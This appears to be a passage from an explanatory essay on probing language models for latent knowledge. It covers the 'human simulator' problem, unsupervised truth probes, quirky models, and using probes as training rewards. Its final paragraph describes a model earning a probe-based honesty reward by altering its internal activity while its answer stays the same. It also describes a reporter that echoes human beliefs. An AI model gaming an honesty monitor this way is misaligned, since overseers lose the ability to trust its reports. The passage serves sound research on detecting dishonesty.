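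Access to internal activity isn't enough, however, because the reporter in the vault example also has that access and can still become a human simulator. A probe trained on people's labels has the same problem, since it may find the network's representation of what people believe rather than of what is true. To separate the two, the labels would have to be correct in cases where people's beliefs are wrong, and people can't label those cases reliably.

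*Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, tries to find a network's representation of the truth without labels. One clue is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. The representation of the truth should meet this condition, but so should the network's representation of a consistent person's opinions, even if that person is wrong about everything. A probe needs further evidence to tell them apart.

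The probe separated true from false statements about people's languages, but people already knew which of those statements were true. We therefore can't infer from its success how a probe would perform on a question its developers would get wrong. The studies that traced such signals to superficial resemblance or familiarity give another reason for caution.

A harder test is to build a model whose knowledge is hidden from its users but known to the researchers. Friedl and colleagues call for more such experiments and cite the "quirky" language models of Mallen and colleagues (2024) as an example. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to explain other networks' internal activity in words. These explanations are also outputs of a trained model, so researchers must again ask whether they describe the activity or only sound right to the people who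 judged them.

Probes could also supply feedback during training, as Friedl and colleagues suggest. Developers might reward a model when its answer agrees with a probe's reading of its internal activity. But the model could earn this reward by changing the activity instead of the answer. Developers would need a second probe, not used in training, to check whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to earn the reward.
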